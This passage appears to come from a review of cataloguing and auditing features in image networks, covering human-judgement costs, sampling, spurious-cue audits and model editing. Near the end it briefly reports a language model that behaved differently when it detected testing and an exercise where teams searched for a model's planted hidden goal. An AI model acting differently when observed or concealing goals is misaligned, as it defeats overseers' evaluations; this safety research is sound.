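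Networks with higher location scores also tended to get more plausible descriptions, but this did not hold for every direction. People could locate some features without being able to describe them accurately, and they accurately described others that they couldn't locate. Anyone who includes descriptions in a catalogue therefore has to test them directly, even if people can predict the units' responses.

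The choice of score also affects which units look clear. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* compared established measures for vision SAEs with an automatic interpretability score. That score had matched human judgements in language models, and the paper checked a version for images in a user study. The established measures did not correlate with one another or with the automatic score. A cataloguer who selects directions by one measure may therefore discard some that score highly on another.

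Klotz (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, tests more directly whether a catalogue entry is correct. The test matches SAE directions to concepts that people have labelled, then shows the network pairs of synthetic pictures that differ in exactly one attribute. A correctly matched direction should respond when its own attribute changes and not when others do. For SAEs trained on CLIP and DINOv2, moderately long lists of directions gave the best results, and very long lists could do worse. Measures of picture similarity favour longer lists, so the two kinds of test can rank catalogues differently.

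An average can also hide unclear units that are very active, as Zhang and Wang found in language models. If 950 units score 0.92 and 50 score 0.55, the average is 0.90. But if those 50 units produce 30 per cent of the layer's activity, the average weighted by activity is 0.81.

Zimmermann and colleagues warn that developers who train networks for a high Machine Interpretability Score (MIS) could end up with networks that score well but are still hard to understand. It is safer to use the score to find problems. If people who have seen 18 examples can't tell the pictures that activate a unit most from those that activate it least, a label based on those examples is unlikely to be reliable, and the catalogue should mark the unit as unexplained until someone has studied it by other means.

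## Dividing a fixed budget between more units and deeper study

On a fixed budget, studying each unit in more depth means covering fewer units. Researchers who paid people to judge units have published enough figures to quantify this tradeoff.

### What a judgement costs

Zimmermann and colleagues spent at least $12,000 on the 2023 two-picture experiment, or about $16 for each of the 767 units. At that rate, testing the 70 million units they later scored by computer would have cost about $1.1 billion, which agrees with their estimate of more than $1 billion.

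The $16 per unit paid for more than one score. The 76,000 usable responses average 99 per unit, because the researchers tested many units with both photographs and synthesised images, and some at several levels of difficulty. Since a single score took 30 responses, Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of InceptionV1, by their count roughly 7,000 units, would take over 200,000 responses and cost around $25,000. That is about $3.60 per unit, and even at this lower rate 70 million units would cost $250 million.

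In 2026, Colin and colleagues paid about 440 people $2.95 each, or about $1,300 before any recruitment fees. They tested about 5,900 SAE directions at about 22 cents each, roughly one-seventieth of the cost per unit in 2023. Most of the saving came from asking fewer questions about each direction, which received only 2.3 usable responses on average. Each usable response cost about 10 cents, compared with 16 cents in 2023, and part of that difference may be fees included in the 2023 total.

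This money does not pay for a tested description of every unit. At the prices Oikarinen and colleagues report, a tested description of one ResNet-50 neuron costs $1.37: 65 cents for the agent MAIA to write it and 72 cents for people to test it. At that rate, 10,000 neurons would cost $13,700.

Synthesised images add computing time. In the 2023 study, one batch of images for one unit took between two and 90 minutes on a single graphics card, depending mostly on the width of the layer. One batch for each of 10,000 neurons would take between two weeks and 20 months on one card. The researchers needed several batches per unit to search for the setting that gave the most varied images while still exciting the unit strongly.

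### What InceptionV1 would take by hand

The table estimates the work for the 10,000 or so neurons that Distill attributes to InceptionV1, with 2,000 hours in a working year.

| Work on each neuron | Hours per neuron | Total hours | Working years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ten minutes' inspection | 0.17 | 1,700 | 0.8 |
| The Circuits team's average pace | 1.7 | 17,000 | 8 |
| Labelling 800 pictures | 2.2 | 22,000 | 11 |
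| The curve study, shared among ten neurons | 50 | 500,000 | 250 |
| The curve study, repeated for every neuron | 500 | 5,000,000 | 2,500 |

Every row except the first needs further assumptions. The team's pace is a guess based on two rough figures. Olah and colleagues mention spending thousands of hours on individual neurons, and they believed they understood about 3,000 of them quite well. If "thousands" means 5,000 hours, each neuron took an average of 100 minutes.

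The labelling row covers just one experiment from *Curve Detectors*, the article on the curve study, and allows ten seconds for each of the 800 pictures.

The last two rows assume that the months of work on the curve detectors amounted to 500 hours, about three months for one person. Each neuron would need 50 hours if every neuron belonged to a family of ten, and the full 500 if none did. The true figure for a network like InceptionV1 lies between the two, and later neurons may take longer because they are harder to test with drawings. Even if the assumed 500 hours is five times too high, the shorter of these two plans would still take 50 working years.

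Spending ten minutes on each neuron is affordable by comparison. For 10,000 neurons, it would cost $25,000 at $15 an hour, the rate that Zimmermann and colleagues aimed to pay participants. They estimated the same cost for testing 7,000 units. A researcher would cost more than a participant but could write a description of each neuron, which the two-picture test does not produce.

### A pilot with 80 neurons

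Colin and colleagues ran a pilot to decide how to divide their budget. They collected judgements on 80 DINOv2 neurons, whose average interpretability score was 0.5555, and simulated smaller experiments by repeatedly sampling from this data. Some simulations used only 10, 30 or 60 of the neurons, and others used fewer pictures and responses per neuron, apparently while keeping all 80.

The table shows how much the average varied across 200 simulations of each design. The last three columns are calculations. The first two give the number of responses each design would need if the full data contained 10 or 30 responses per neuron, and the third estimates the error in estimating the average for a network with thousands of neurons.

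| Design | Reported spread | Responses (10 per neuron) | Responses (30 per neuron) | Error for a large network |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 neurons | ±0.029 | 100 | 300 | ±0.031 |
| 30 neurons | ±0.014 | 300 | 900 | ±0.018 |
| 60 neurons | ±0.006 | 600 | 1,800 | ±0.013 |
| 80 neurons, 1 picture, 1 response | ±0.038 | 80 | 80 | ±0.039 |
| 80 neurons, 1 picture, 3 responses | ±0.028 | 240 | 240 | ±0.030 |
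| 80 neurons, 10 pictures, 1 response each | ±0.008 | 800 | 800 | ±0.014 |

Colin and colleagues concluded that the number of units matters more than the number of responses on each. They point out that 30 neurons with all their responses gave a steadier average than all 80 neurons with one picture and three responses each. But the design with 30 neurons is the deeper of the two, so taken alone, this comparison shows that dropping 50 neurons disturbed the average less than dropping most of the responses on every neuron.

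The designs also require different numbers of responses, and their ranking in the pilot depends on how many responses were collected per neuron, which is uncertain. Colin and colleagues describe the pilot as having ten trials per feature, but they also simulated ten pictures per neuron and three responses to one picture, which suggests that the full data may have contained 30 responses per neuron. At ten responses per neuron, the 30-neuron design needs 300 responses and is twice as steady as the design that needs 240. At 30 per neuron, it needs 900 and is less steady than the design that spreads 800 responses over all 80 neurons.

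Drawing from the same 80 neurons also makes the errors look too small. A sample of 60 contains three-quarters of the neurons it is compared with, so its average can't be far from theirs. The reported spreads for 10, 30 and 60 neurons are close to

(0.098/√*n*) × √(1 − *n*/80)

where *n* is the number of neurons in the sample and 0.098 is the standard deviation between neurons that fits the results. The second factor shrinks to zero as *n* approaches 80. In a large network it stays close to 1, so the error with 60 neurons is about 0.013, more than twice the reported spread.

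Even the average of all 80 neurons could differ from the network's average by about 0.011, and collecting more responses on those neurons would not make them more typical of the network. Colin and colleagues also make this argument, and it is a stronger reason than the simulated spreads for their decision to test thousands of directions.

### How many responses to collect on each unit

A standard formula separates the error that comes from the choice of units from the error in judging them. If a researcher draws *n* units at random from a large network and collects *m* independent responses on each, the variance of the estimated average is

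variance = σᵤ²/*n* + σₜ²/(*nm*)

Here σᵤ² is the variance between the units' true scores, and σₜ² is the variance of a single response around its unit's true score. Studying more units reduces both terms, but collecting more responses per unit reduces only the second.

If every response cost the same and nothing else cost anything, the best plan would be one response on each of as many units as possible. But each new unit may have a set-up cost, such as the time to synthesise its images or the time a researcher needs to get to know it. Let *c*ᵤ be the set-up cost of a unit and *c*ₜ the cost of a response. A budget *B* then pays for *B*/(*c*ᵤ + *mc*ₜ) units, and the variance becomes

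variance = (σᵤ² + σₜ²/*m*)(*c*ᵤ + *mc*ₜ)/*B*

Multiplying out the brackets gives a term that grows with *m*, σᵤ²*c*ₜ*m*, and a term that shrinks, σₜ²*c*ᵤ/*m*. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so the best number of responses per unit is

*m* = √[(*c*ᵤ/*c*ₜ) × (σₜ²/σᵤ²)]

Because the budget does not appear in this formula, a researcher with twice the money should study twice as many units, each in the same depth.

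Suppose people answer right-or-wrong questions correctly 80 per cent of the time, so σₜ² is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. Suppose also that the units' scores have a standard deviation of ten percentage points, so σᵤ² is 0.01. If setting up a unit costs the same as one response, *m* is √16, or 4. If it costs 25 times as much, *m* is √400, or 20. The table shows the results for a budget that would pay for 4,500 responses if set-up were free.

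| Responses per unit | Units (set-up costs 1 response) | Error | Units (set-up costs 25 responses) | Error |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2,250 | ±0.0087 | 173 | ±0.031 |
| 4 | 900 | ±0.0075 | 155 | ±0.018 |
| 20 | 214 | ±0.0092 | 100 | ±0.0134 |
| 30 | 145 | ±0.0103 | 82 | ±0.0137 |
| 100 | 45 | ±0.016 | 36 | ±0.018 |

A researcher doesn't need to know the costs exactly, because the error changes slowly near the best number of responses. Choosing 30 responses instead of 20 makes almost no difference to the error when set-up is expensive, but choosing a single response more than doubles it.

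Zimmermann and colleagues collected 30 responses on each of 84 units per network. They chose the number of units after a small trial on themselves and other members of their laboratory, which suggested that about 86 units would be enough to detect a difference of ten percentage points between two networks. With the variances above, 30 responses per unit would be best for estimating an average only if setting up a unit cost as much as 56 responses. If setting up a unit cost the same as one response, the same budget would have covered four responses on each of about 520 units, and the error would have fallen from 1.4 percentage points to 1.0.

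But they also wanted to score individual units, and four responses are far too few for that. The error on one unit's score is √(σₜ²/*m*), which is 20 percentage points with four responses and 7 with 30 responses. If three of four people get a unit right, the unit could be completely clear, or all four people could have been guessing.

A full catalogue has the same requirement. Because it includes every unit, the choice of units adds no error, and the network's average is easy to estimate. But a reader looks up one unit at a time, so the cataloguer has to choose *m* based on how accurate each entry must be.

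The same choice arises within a single unit, where a tester can show more pictures or collect more ratings of each one. Oikarinen and colleagues compared these options using descriptions whose correct scores they already knew. With a budget of about 70 cents per description, two ratings per picture worked best when they combined the raters' answers without SigLIP. When they used SigLIP's estimates as starting probabilities, one rating was about as good as two, which left money for more pictures. They expected the final design's correlation estimates to be off by about 16 per cent without SigLIP and 12 per cent with it.

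### What a random sample can miss

Examining a few hundred units can give a good estimate of an average but reveals little about rare kinds of unit. Suppose someone examines 300 randomly chosen units, looking for one that responds to a particular kind of object, and finds none. If a share *p* of all units responded to it, the probability of finding none would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is about 5 per cent when *p* is 1 per cent. The search therefore rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, only shares above about 1 per cent. A network of 10,000 units could still contain about 100 that respond to the object.

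In general, if none of the *n* units studied is of interest, the true share of such units could still be as high as about 3/*n*. The next table gives the sample size needed for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one unit of interest.

| Units of interest in a network of 10,000 | Sample needed |
|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 29 |
| 100 | about 290 |
| 10 | about 2,590 |
| 1 | 9,500 |

These figures assume that the examiner recognises every relevant unit. If the examiner recognises only half of them in a quick inspection, 300 inspected units count as 150, and the upper limit rises to 2 per cent. Longer inspections help only if they increase the recognition rate by a larger factor than they reduce the sample. For example, if an inspection three times as long reveals 90 per cent of relevant units, the same hours cover 100 units, which count as 90. The quicker inspection is better here, but it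 would be useless for a feature that nobody can recognise at a glance.

### Labelling everything, then studying a few

Working in stages lets researchers study some units more deeply than others. A program first labels and scores every unit, and people then study the ones that seem most important or hardest to explain.

The 2024 study by Zimmermann and colleagues gives a small example of ranking units by clarity. The program predicted average scores of 0.99 for the 42 clearest unused units in each network, and 0.63 and 0.59 for the 42 least clear in InceptionV1 and ResNet-50. People's scores on the test were close to these predictions. At the 2023 rate of $2.79 per person, paying the 236 participants would have cost about $660. Finding the same extremes in InceptionV1 without the program would have meant testing every unit on people, for about $25,000.

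An opaque unit is likely to have a poor label, but it may have little effect on what the network does. Colin and colleagues ranked directions by importance instead. They estimated how much each direction contributed to the decision by multiplying its activity by the rate at which the network's score for a category changes with that activity.

They selected the three directions that contributed most to each model's decision on each of 559 photographs, making 1,677 selections per model. Many directions were selected more than once, so the selections included only 545 of the 7,680 listed directions (7 per cent) in CLIP and 1,305 (17 per cent) in ViT-B. A cataloguer could therefore describe the top three contributors to every one of these decisions by writing only a small part of a full catalogue. But the top three may account for only part of each decision, and a different set of photographs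 would add other directions to describe.

Ablation measures a unit's importance more directly, by removing the unit and recording what the network then gets wrong. The damage from removing InceptionV1's detector of right-facing heads and necks suggests that the network can depend on very few units to recognize some categories, at least from one side. But one selected example does not show how many units a typical category needs.

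To test which units a network needs to recognise a category, a researcher could rank them by their effect on that category and remove them in order until recognition fails. Keeping those units and removing the rest of the layer would show whether they are also sufficient. The initial ranking takes little computing time. Removing each of 10,000 neurons in turn and testing the network on 1,000 pictures requires 10 million runs, which would take under three hours at an assumed 1,000 pictures per second.

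### Units that a ranking overlooks

Removing one unit at a time can underrate units that carry the same signal, such as the dog detectors over which InceptionV1 spreads its car signal. Removing any one of these might barely affect how well the network recognises cars, because the others still carry the signal. Each would then rank low, even if removing them all would seriously impair car recognition. Removing units in groups would reveal this, but 10,000 neurons form about 50 million pairs, so a researcher needs some idea of which groups to try.

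Rare features are easy to overlook because a ranking usually averages over many pictures. Suppose one unit changes a category score by 0.1 in half of all pictures, and another changes it by 10 in one picture in 10,000. Their average effects are 0.05 and 0.001, so the common unit ranks far above the rare one, even though the rare one has 100 times the effect when it is active.

Ranking units by their largest effect helps only if the test pictures include the rare feature. A feature that occurs in one picture in 10,000 has about a 5 per cent chance of appearing in a set of 559 photographs. ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs would include about five examples, but a ranking based on ImageNet will still miss any feature that never occurs there.

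Ranking units by opacity has a similar weakness. The examples that activate a unit most strongly can be easy to interpret and still not show a second, weaker function. Such a unit ranks low for opacity, so it keeps its automatic label and never gets the deeper study that might reveal the mistake.

For these reasons, every unit should have some chance of careful study, however low it ranks. The importance sampling that Oikarinen and colleagues used to pick pictures works this way, because a small constant in its formula gives every picture some chance of being picked.

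The correction for unequal chances of selection also works for units. Suppose a cataloguer studies 200 of the 1,000 highest-ranked units and 90 of the other 9,000, and finds 40 wrong labels in the first group and nine in the second. The raw error rate is 49 in 290, or 17 per cent. But each unit studied in the first group represents five units, and each one in the second represents 100, so the estimate for the network is 200 + 900 = 1,100 wrong labels out of 10,000, or 11 per cent.

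### A staged plan for 2,000 hours

A working year allows twelve minutes for each of 10,000 neurons, or 40 hours for each of 50. The table shows one way to divide the time between these extremes.

| Stage | Neurons | Time for each | Hours |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Automatic label, test and ranking | 10,000 | no work by hand | 0 |
| Check of the most important and most opaque | 3,000 | 10 minutes | 500 |
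| Careful study of neurons from that group | 30 | 40 hours | 1,200 |
| Random audit of the other 7,000 | 300 | 1 hour | 300 |

At the prices Oikarinen and colleagues report, the automatic stage would cost about $13,700 in addition to the researcher's time. If some of the 30 carefully studied neurons belong to families, what the researcher learns about them will also improve the entries for other neurons in those families.

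The audit takes 15 per cent of the hours and is the only check on the 7,000 neurons that ranked too low for anyone to look at. If 30 of the 300 labels audited are wrong, then about 10 per cent of the 7,000 entries are wrong, or roughly 700, with a margin of about three percentage points either way. The cataloguer could then move hours from careful study to quick checks. If none of the 300 are wrong, up to about 70 of the 7,000 could still be wrong.

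## When a catalogue repays its cost

The purpose of a catalogue determines whether it matters that 70 of its 7,000 entries may be wrong. Someone looking for the causes of a classifier's mistakes can tolerate these errors, because each cause is useful to know even if the search misses others. But the errors matter if the goal is to show that a network has no feature of a certain kind, since any of the 70 entries could be an incorrect description of such a feature.

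### Finding misleading cues

A classifier may learn to recognise a category by something that tends to appear with it, called a spurious feature. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) calls such a feature harmful if it is enough on its own to make the classifier predict the category. About 15 per cent of ImageNet's training photographs of hummingbirds show a bird feeder, and several classifiers label a photograph of a feeder with no bird as a hummingbird. Accuracy on ordinary test photographs doesn't reveal the problem, because the feeders in them appear with hummingbirds.

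Two teams have searched all 1,000 ImageNet categories for such features by hand. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended a method from *Salient ImageNet* (2021), which had covered 232 categories. The team used a network trained to withstand small, deliberate changes to its input, which makes its features easier to visualise. For each category, they selected the five neurons in the last hidden layer that best predicted it. Five online workers looked at pictures and heat maps for each neuron and decided whether it detected part of the object, a separate object or the background. By majority vote, the workers judged 630 of the 5,000 pairs of category and neuron to be spurious. These pairs affected 357 categories, including 15 in which all five neurons were spurious.

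The researchers judged neuron-category pairs because the same neuron can be spurious for one category and essential for another. One neuron that seems to detect mountains, for example, is spurious for marmots and skis but essential for volcanoes. To reveal the problem, its catalogue entry would have to list the categories that depend on the neuron, not just the label "mountain".

Neuhaus and colleagues looked for combinations of neurons instead. A category's score is a weighted sum of the activations in the last hidden layer, plus a constant. For each category, they found the directions along which the weighted activations vary most across its training photographs. The score of category *k* for picture *x* is then

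*f*ₖ(*x*) = *c*ₖ + Σ αₗ(*x*)

where αₗ is the contribution of direction *l* and *c*ₖ is a constant. They synthesised an image for each of the 128 leading directions and kept the ten whose images the network most confidently assigned to the category. A researcher looked at these images, along with photographs and heat maps, for about 45 seconds per category. The whole search took 13 hours and produced 337 candidates. A second person checked them and kept 322, in 233 categories.

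That is 4.5 seconds per direction, compared with the ten minutes per neuron assumed for a quick inspection of InceptionV1. The search was this fast because the researcher only had to decide whether a direction showed something other than the object, without describing it or testing its weak responses. But the second person checked only the directions the first had marked, which removed false alarms but could not find anything the first had missed.

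The two totals are not directly comparable, because the teams used different networks and criteria. When Neuhaus and colleagues applied their method to the other team's network, one of the top five directions for hummingbirds corresponded to bird feeders, a cue that none of the top five neurons had revealed. A careful search can therefore miss a cue if it examines the wrong kind of unit.

To confirm that the features were harmful, Neuhaus and colleagues collected 75 photographs for each of 100 features that showed the feature but not the object. They measured how often a classifier gave a real example of the category a higher probability than one of these photographs. A classifier unaffected by the feature would score 1. The network they had searched scored 0.630, and strong classifiers not used in the search scored between 0.80 and 0.94. Only photographs that fooled at least two of four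 classifiers were included, so the scores don't show how often an ordinary picture of a bird feeder would be misclassified.

Some methods detect misleading cues without descriptions of units. Kang (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, removes the patches of a picture one at a time, and applies the method to ImageNet and to the classification of breast masses. A picture with 196 patches takes 196 extra runs. The method can show which part of a picture influenced the decision, but someone still has to work out what the influential patches have in common.

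A program can also look for suspicious connections between units. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (Chen, Li and Peng, 2026) uses cross-layer transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to reproduce part of each layer's computation. The researchers read the connections between units from the weights and multiply each one by how often the two units are active together. They flag possible shortcuts by comparing a connection's strength with this frequency, so nobody has to label the units first.

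Researchers checked that the connections matter by disabling the ten most important units for each of 50 categories. CLIP's average accuracy fell from 60 to 22 per cent, while disabling random units did not reduce it. For DINO, a network trained without labels, accuracy fell only from 76 to 62 per cent. A network can therefore depend heavily on ten units to recognise a category, but how heavily varies between networks.

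Broad inspection is more useful when nobody knows what kind of cue to expect. *BlueGlass* (2025) reports that manual inspection of SAE directions in an object detector found one that responds strongly to hands, which the study treats as a spurious feature. Nobody had to suspect hands beforehand to find it, but the response alone does not show that hands cause the detector to make mistakes.

### Auditing a deployed model

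An auditor usually has a list of things the model should and should not rely on, so an index of its units may be more useful than a full description of each. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, built one that people can search by typing text. For each neuron, SemanticLens collects the pictures that activate it most, typically 30, and crops them to the relevant region. A network similar to CLIP turns each crop into a list of numbers, and the average of these lists represents the neuron. Because CLIP represents text in the same way, the program can rank neurons by how well they match a query:

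score = cos(*q*, *v*) − cos(*e*, *v*)

Here *q* represents the query, *v* the neuron and *e* an empty text, and cos is the cosine similarity. Subtracting the second term reduces matches unrelated to the query. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a search for "watermark" found neurons that detect text printed over a photograph. Earlier studies had found such neurons more or less by chance.

To audit a category, the user lists valid and spurious concepts, and the program estimates how much each neuron contributes to the decision. For "ox", the ResNet-50 relied on horns and rough fur, but also on palm trees, carts and Indian people. Dreyer and colleagues audited 26 more categories and found none that relied on valid concepts alone. "Shovel" relied partly on snow, and a neuron for dark-skinned people contributed to "steel drum".

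A spurious neuron can contribute to decisions without causing mistakes. When generated pictures showed only palm trees, only carts or only Indian people, with no ox, the network's score for "ox" was almost always lower than for a real ox. When the pictures showed all three together, still without an ox, "ox" was among its top five guesses more than half the time. An auditor therefore has to test combinations of cues as well as single ones.

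The index also shows which influential neurons match nothing on the user's list. The researchers inspected these by hand and found neurons for palm trees, watermarks and Indian people in one of the earlier layers. A search limited to concepts the auditor had thought of would have missed them. A complete automatic index, followed by manual work on the neurons it leaves unmatched, therefore combines wide coverage with a manageable amount of labour.

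Dreyer and colleagues also audited a network that detects melanoma, a form of skin cancer. They took the valid concepts from a dermatologists' rule covering a lesion's asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and changes over time. The network had neurons for several valid signs of melanoma, including irregular streaks and a blue-white veil. But red skin and blue plasters counted strongly towards "not melanoma", and rulers counted slightly more towards melanoma. The audit gave the developers a list of faults to correct, which an accuracy figure would not have done.

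### Editing a model

Dreyer and colleagues tried to correct the melanoma detector by disabling 40 faulty neurons out of the 512 in its last hidden layer. Accuracy improved slightly on photographs without plasters, rulers or red skin. But when they tinted photographs red, accuracy on lesions other than melanoma still fell by more than 20 per cent, evidently because other neurons also carried information about skin colour.

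Retraining worked much better. The researchers used the labelled neurons to find and remove training photographs with these artefacts, then added artificial artefacts to other photographs at random, so that artefacts no longer predicted the diagnosis. In this case the catalogue was more useful for finding bad training data than for editing the network. Singla and colleagues also used their labels for training, by adding noise to the parts of a picture that don't show the object. This raised accuracy on pictures with noisy backgrounds by 12 percentage points without reducing accuracy on ordinary pictures.

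Editing can still help when retraining is impractical. SpuFix, a method from Neuhaus and colleagues, subtracts each spurious direction's contribution from the category's score whenever that contribution is positive. In the network they had searched, this raised the score on the test with isolated cues from 0.630 to 0.763, closing about a third of the gap to a perfect score, and lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.6 percentage points.

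More recent methods edit learned directions. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) report that SAE directions in the text-processing part of an image generator can steer the images it produces. Chen and colleagues intervene on the units behind individual predictions and report an 11.0 per cent improvement over other methods on Waterbirds, a dataset in which the background is a misleading clue to the type of bird.

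To edit a feature, a developer needs to find nearly all the units that carry it, but doesn't need to describe the rest of the network. The developer then needs to test the network's behaviour after each edit. In the melanoma detector, for example, forty plausible labels were not enough to predict what would happen when the researchers disabled the neurons.

### Comparing models and making discoveries

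Researchers can compare two networks without studying any unit deeply, as long as they describe both in the same way. Dreyer and colleagues match each neuron in network *M* with the most similar neuron in network *N* and average the similarities:

*S*(*M* → *N*) = (1/|*M*|) Σᵥ maxᵤ cos(*v*, *u*)

The neurons *v* are in *M*, the neurons *u* are in *N*, and |*M*| is the number of neurons in *M*. The measure depends on direction. If *N* has every feature of *M* and many others, *S*(*M* → *N*) will be high but *S*(*N* → *M*) may be low. The calculation needs every neuron in both networks, but a program can do all of it.

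A comparison of two ResNet-50s shows that an average can hide differences between individual features. Both networks learned about birds, but one used the same feature, for mop-like textures, for both mops and Komondors, a breed of dog with a corded white coat. The other network, trained for longer, had a separate feature for the dog. Someone who wants to know why two networks behave differently needs to see such examples, and the similarity scores can help find them.

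A program can also pick out the few directions that matter for a particular question. Olson and colleagues looked for features that represent natural groups of ImageNet categories, such as whales or woodwind instruments. For each SAE direction, they found the smallest group in an existing hierarchy of concepts that contained every category activating the direction, then calculated the share of the group's categories that activated it. Across the 40 layers of DINOv2, this share exceeded 99 per cent for 479 of 491,520 SAE directions, compared with none of the 61,440 original neurons and six of 491,520 random directions. They did not have to describe every direction, because the hierarchy already named the groups.

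Specialised networks might also teach experts something new about their subject. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, studied a network that distinguishes 70 families of aircraft with 92.2 per cent accuracy. The SAE had 8,192 directions. Sharma saved the 100 with the strongest top activations for inspection and tested eight by disabling them. These responded to parts such as landing gear, fuselage windows and the struts between a biplane's wings. Some responded to a mixture of features, and information about an aircraft's type was often spread over several directions.

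Aircraft engineers already know every part on that list. To discover something new, researchers would need to find a feature that influences the network's decisions but that experts can't name, and then find evidence from outside the network that it reflects something real. Automatic labels are of limited help in finding such features because they tend to describe units in familiar words. The most promising entries may be those marked as influential but unexplained, which an expert could then study in depth.

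### Showing that a feature is absent

Researchers use the term "enumerative safety" for checking a complete list of a model's features to show that none is dangerous. For example, a developer might want to show that no feature in an image network identifies a patient's ethnicity. This is the most demanding use of a catalogue because the list must be complete, each entry must be accurate over the unit's whole range of activation, and whatever the list leaves unexplained must be harmless.

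Neither kind of list satisfies the first premise. A list of neurons omits any feature spread over several neurons, and a list of learned directions changes with the SAE's size and random seed.

Comparing two lists can help estimate how many features are missing. Suppose reviewers find 60 features of a certain kind in one list and 50 in the other, and 30 features appear in both. The second list then contains half of the first list's features. If the lists are independent, the second list also contains about half of all such features, which suggests a total of about 100. The two lists together contain 80, so about 20 are missing from both. But the lists are unlikely to be independent, since a feature that is easy for one SAE to find is probably easy for the other. The true number missing would then be higher.

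Failing to find a feature is weaker evidence than finding one. Dreyer and colleagues found no neuron in their ResNet-50 that matched Angus or Hereford cattle, and took this as a gap in what the network had learned. They may be right, but SemanticLens represents each neuron by the examples that activate it most strongly, so the search would miss a neuron that responds weakly to Hereford cattle, or a combination of neurons that represents them.

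The second premise requires much more accurate entries than researchers can now write. People are much worse at predicting a neuron's response when the pictures are less extreme, and the best of the descriptions tested account for only a few per cent of the variation in activation. Longer lists also require more accurate entries. Suppose each of 10,000 entries has the same independent probability *q* of concealing a dangerous feature. The probability that none does is (1 − *q*)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which reaches 95 per cent only if *q* is below about 1 in 195,000. An audit of 300 entries could not establish a rate nearly that low, even if it found no errors.

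The third premise concerns what an SAE fails to reproduce, and the evidence for it is mixed. CLIP's error on one task fell slightly when researchers replaced some of its activations with an SAE's approximation, so part of what the SAE missed may be noise. But average accuracy would barely change if the SAE missed a feature that matters in only 1 picture in 10,000.

Results from Olson and colleagues suggest that the remainder can matter on unfamiliar pictures. They trained one simple classifier on DINOv2's original output and another on the SAE's directions. The SAE version was 0.6 percentage points more accurate on ordinary photographs but 8.8 points less accurate on paintings, cartoons and sculptures. The SAE had learned from ordinary photographs and may have dropped information that matters for art. Or it may have kept that information, but the classifier learned to use it in a way that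 suited only photographs.

The melanoma detector gives more direct evidence against the premises. The researchers disabled every neuron they had labelled as an artefact detector, but the network still responded to artefacts. Their method was not designed to prove that no artefact detectors remained, and a more thorough search might have found the rest. Still, anyone who had relied on the labels to certify that the edited network ignored artefacts would have been wrong.

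A developer can sometimes make a narrower claim, that the uninspected directions changed a category's score by less than a stated amount on a given set of pictures. In the last hidden layer, the contributions in the formula of Neuhaus and colleagues add up exactly to the category's score. If people have inspected ten directions, anyone can therefore calculate how much the rest contributed on those pictures. This replaces an assumption about the remaining directions with a measurement, though it doesn't rule out a feature that the pictures never activated.

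### Complete understanding or targeted questions

Interpretability researchers disagree about whether to aim for complete understanding. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) contrast an "ambitious" approach with a "pragmatic" one. They attribute the first to a 2025 essay by Gao and the second to a 2025 essay by Nanda and colleagues. Most of the dispute concerns language models, but it applies to image networks too.

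Supporters of the ambitious approach argue that partial understanding can't guarantee the safety of future systems. Researchers who use a tool to find many dangerous features still learn little about those it misses, and a model might behave well in tests but contain something that would appear in other circumstances. To rule this out, researchers need a theory that predicts what the model will do.

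Supporters of the pragmatic approach reply that researchers can do a lot of good without a complete theory. They recommend choosing tasks that can be measured on today's models and resemble future safety problems, then using whichever method works best, even if it ignores the model's internals. Barez and colleagues give the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model that behaved differently when it detected that it was being tested. Researchers added a direction to its activations, which suppressed this effect while they observed its behaviour. They didn't need to know how the model detected tests. In another example, researchers gave a model a hidden goal and asked several teams to find it, to compare their methods.

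To judge how useful a method is, we need to compare it with simpler ones. A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations, trained on labelled examples to detect one known property. It requires no catalogue, and the comparison by Olson and colleagues shows how well such classifiers can perform. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of linear classifiers trained on a network's original output and on SAE directions. The last two columns give averages over four harder test sets of unusual photographs, sketches and art.

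| Network | Ordinary photographs, original output | Ordinary photographs, SAE | Harder sets, original output | Harder sets, SAE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DINOv2 | 83.2 | 83.8 | 67.6 | 66.7 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 81.9 | 55.8 | 55.4 |
| ResNet | 80.1 | 78.3 | 32.4 | 29.4 |

The SAE version scored higher in seven of the 15 comparisons of network and test set and lower in eight, and its average on the harder sets was lower for every network. Olson and colleagues describe the SAE results as an improvement on unfamiliar pictures, which is true for some test sets. They add that more tuning might have raised the simpler classifiers' scores. These results give little reason to train an SAE first for detecting a known category.

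Defenders of broad catalogues can answer that a probe finds only what someone has thought to label. Nobody would have trained a probe for hands in an object detector without already suspecting a problem. A pragmatic researcher might reply that a quick search of influential units can also turn up surprises, as the ImageNet searches did. They might add that no existing catalogue is complete enough to offer the guarantee that would justify the extra work.

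According to Barez and colleagues, advocates of the ambitious approach accept that current tools fall far short. Gao proposes starting with lenient measures of progress and making them stricter as methods improve. One measure is whether people can use a feature's description to predict its activations. Another is whether a proposed circuit is necessary and sufficient for the behaviour it is meant to explain. Some researchers also design networks to be easier to understand from the start, which could reduce the work needed for a complete account.

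Barez and colleagues recommend the pragmatic approach for immediate safety work and the ambitious one for the long-term goal of guaranteeing that harmful behaviour is absent. They rate the ambitious approach as more robust against deceptive models but much harder to scale. Most of the practical results from image networks so far came from targeted searches or automatic indexes, which supports the first recommendation. None of those results established that a feature was absent, so they don't refute the second. But the ambitious approach can't yet provide that guarantee, so choosing it for that purpose now means funding research.

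### How long a catalogue stays useful

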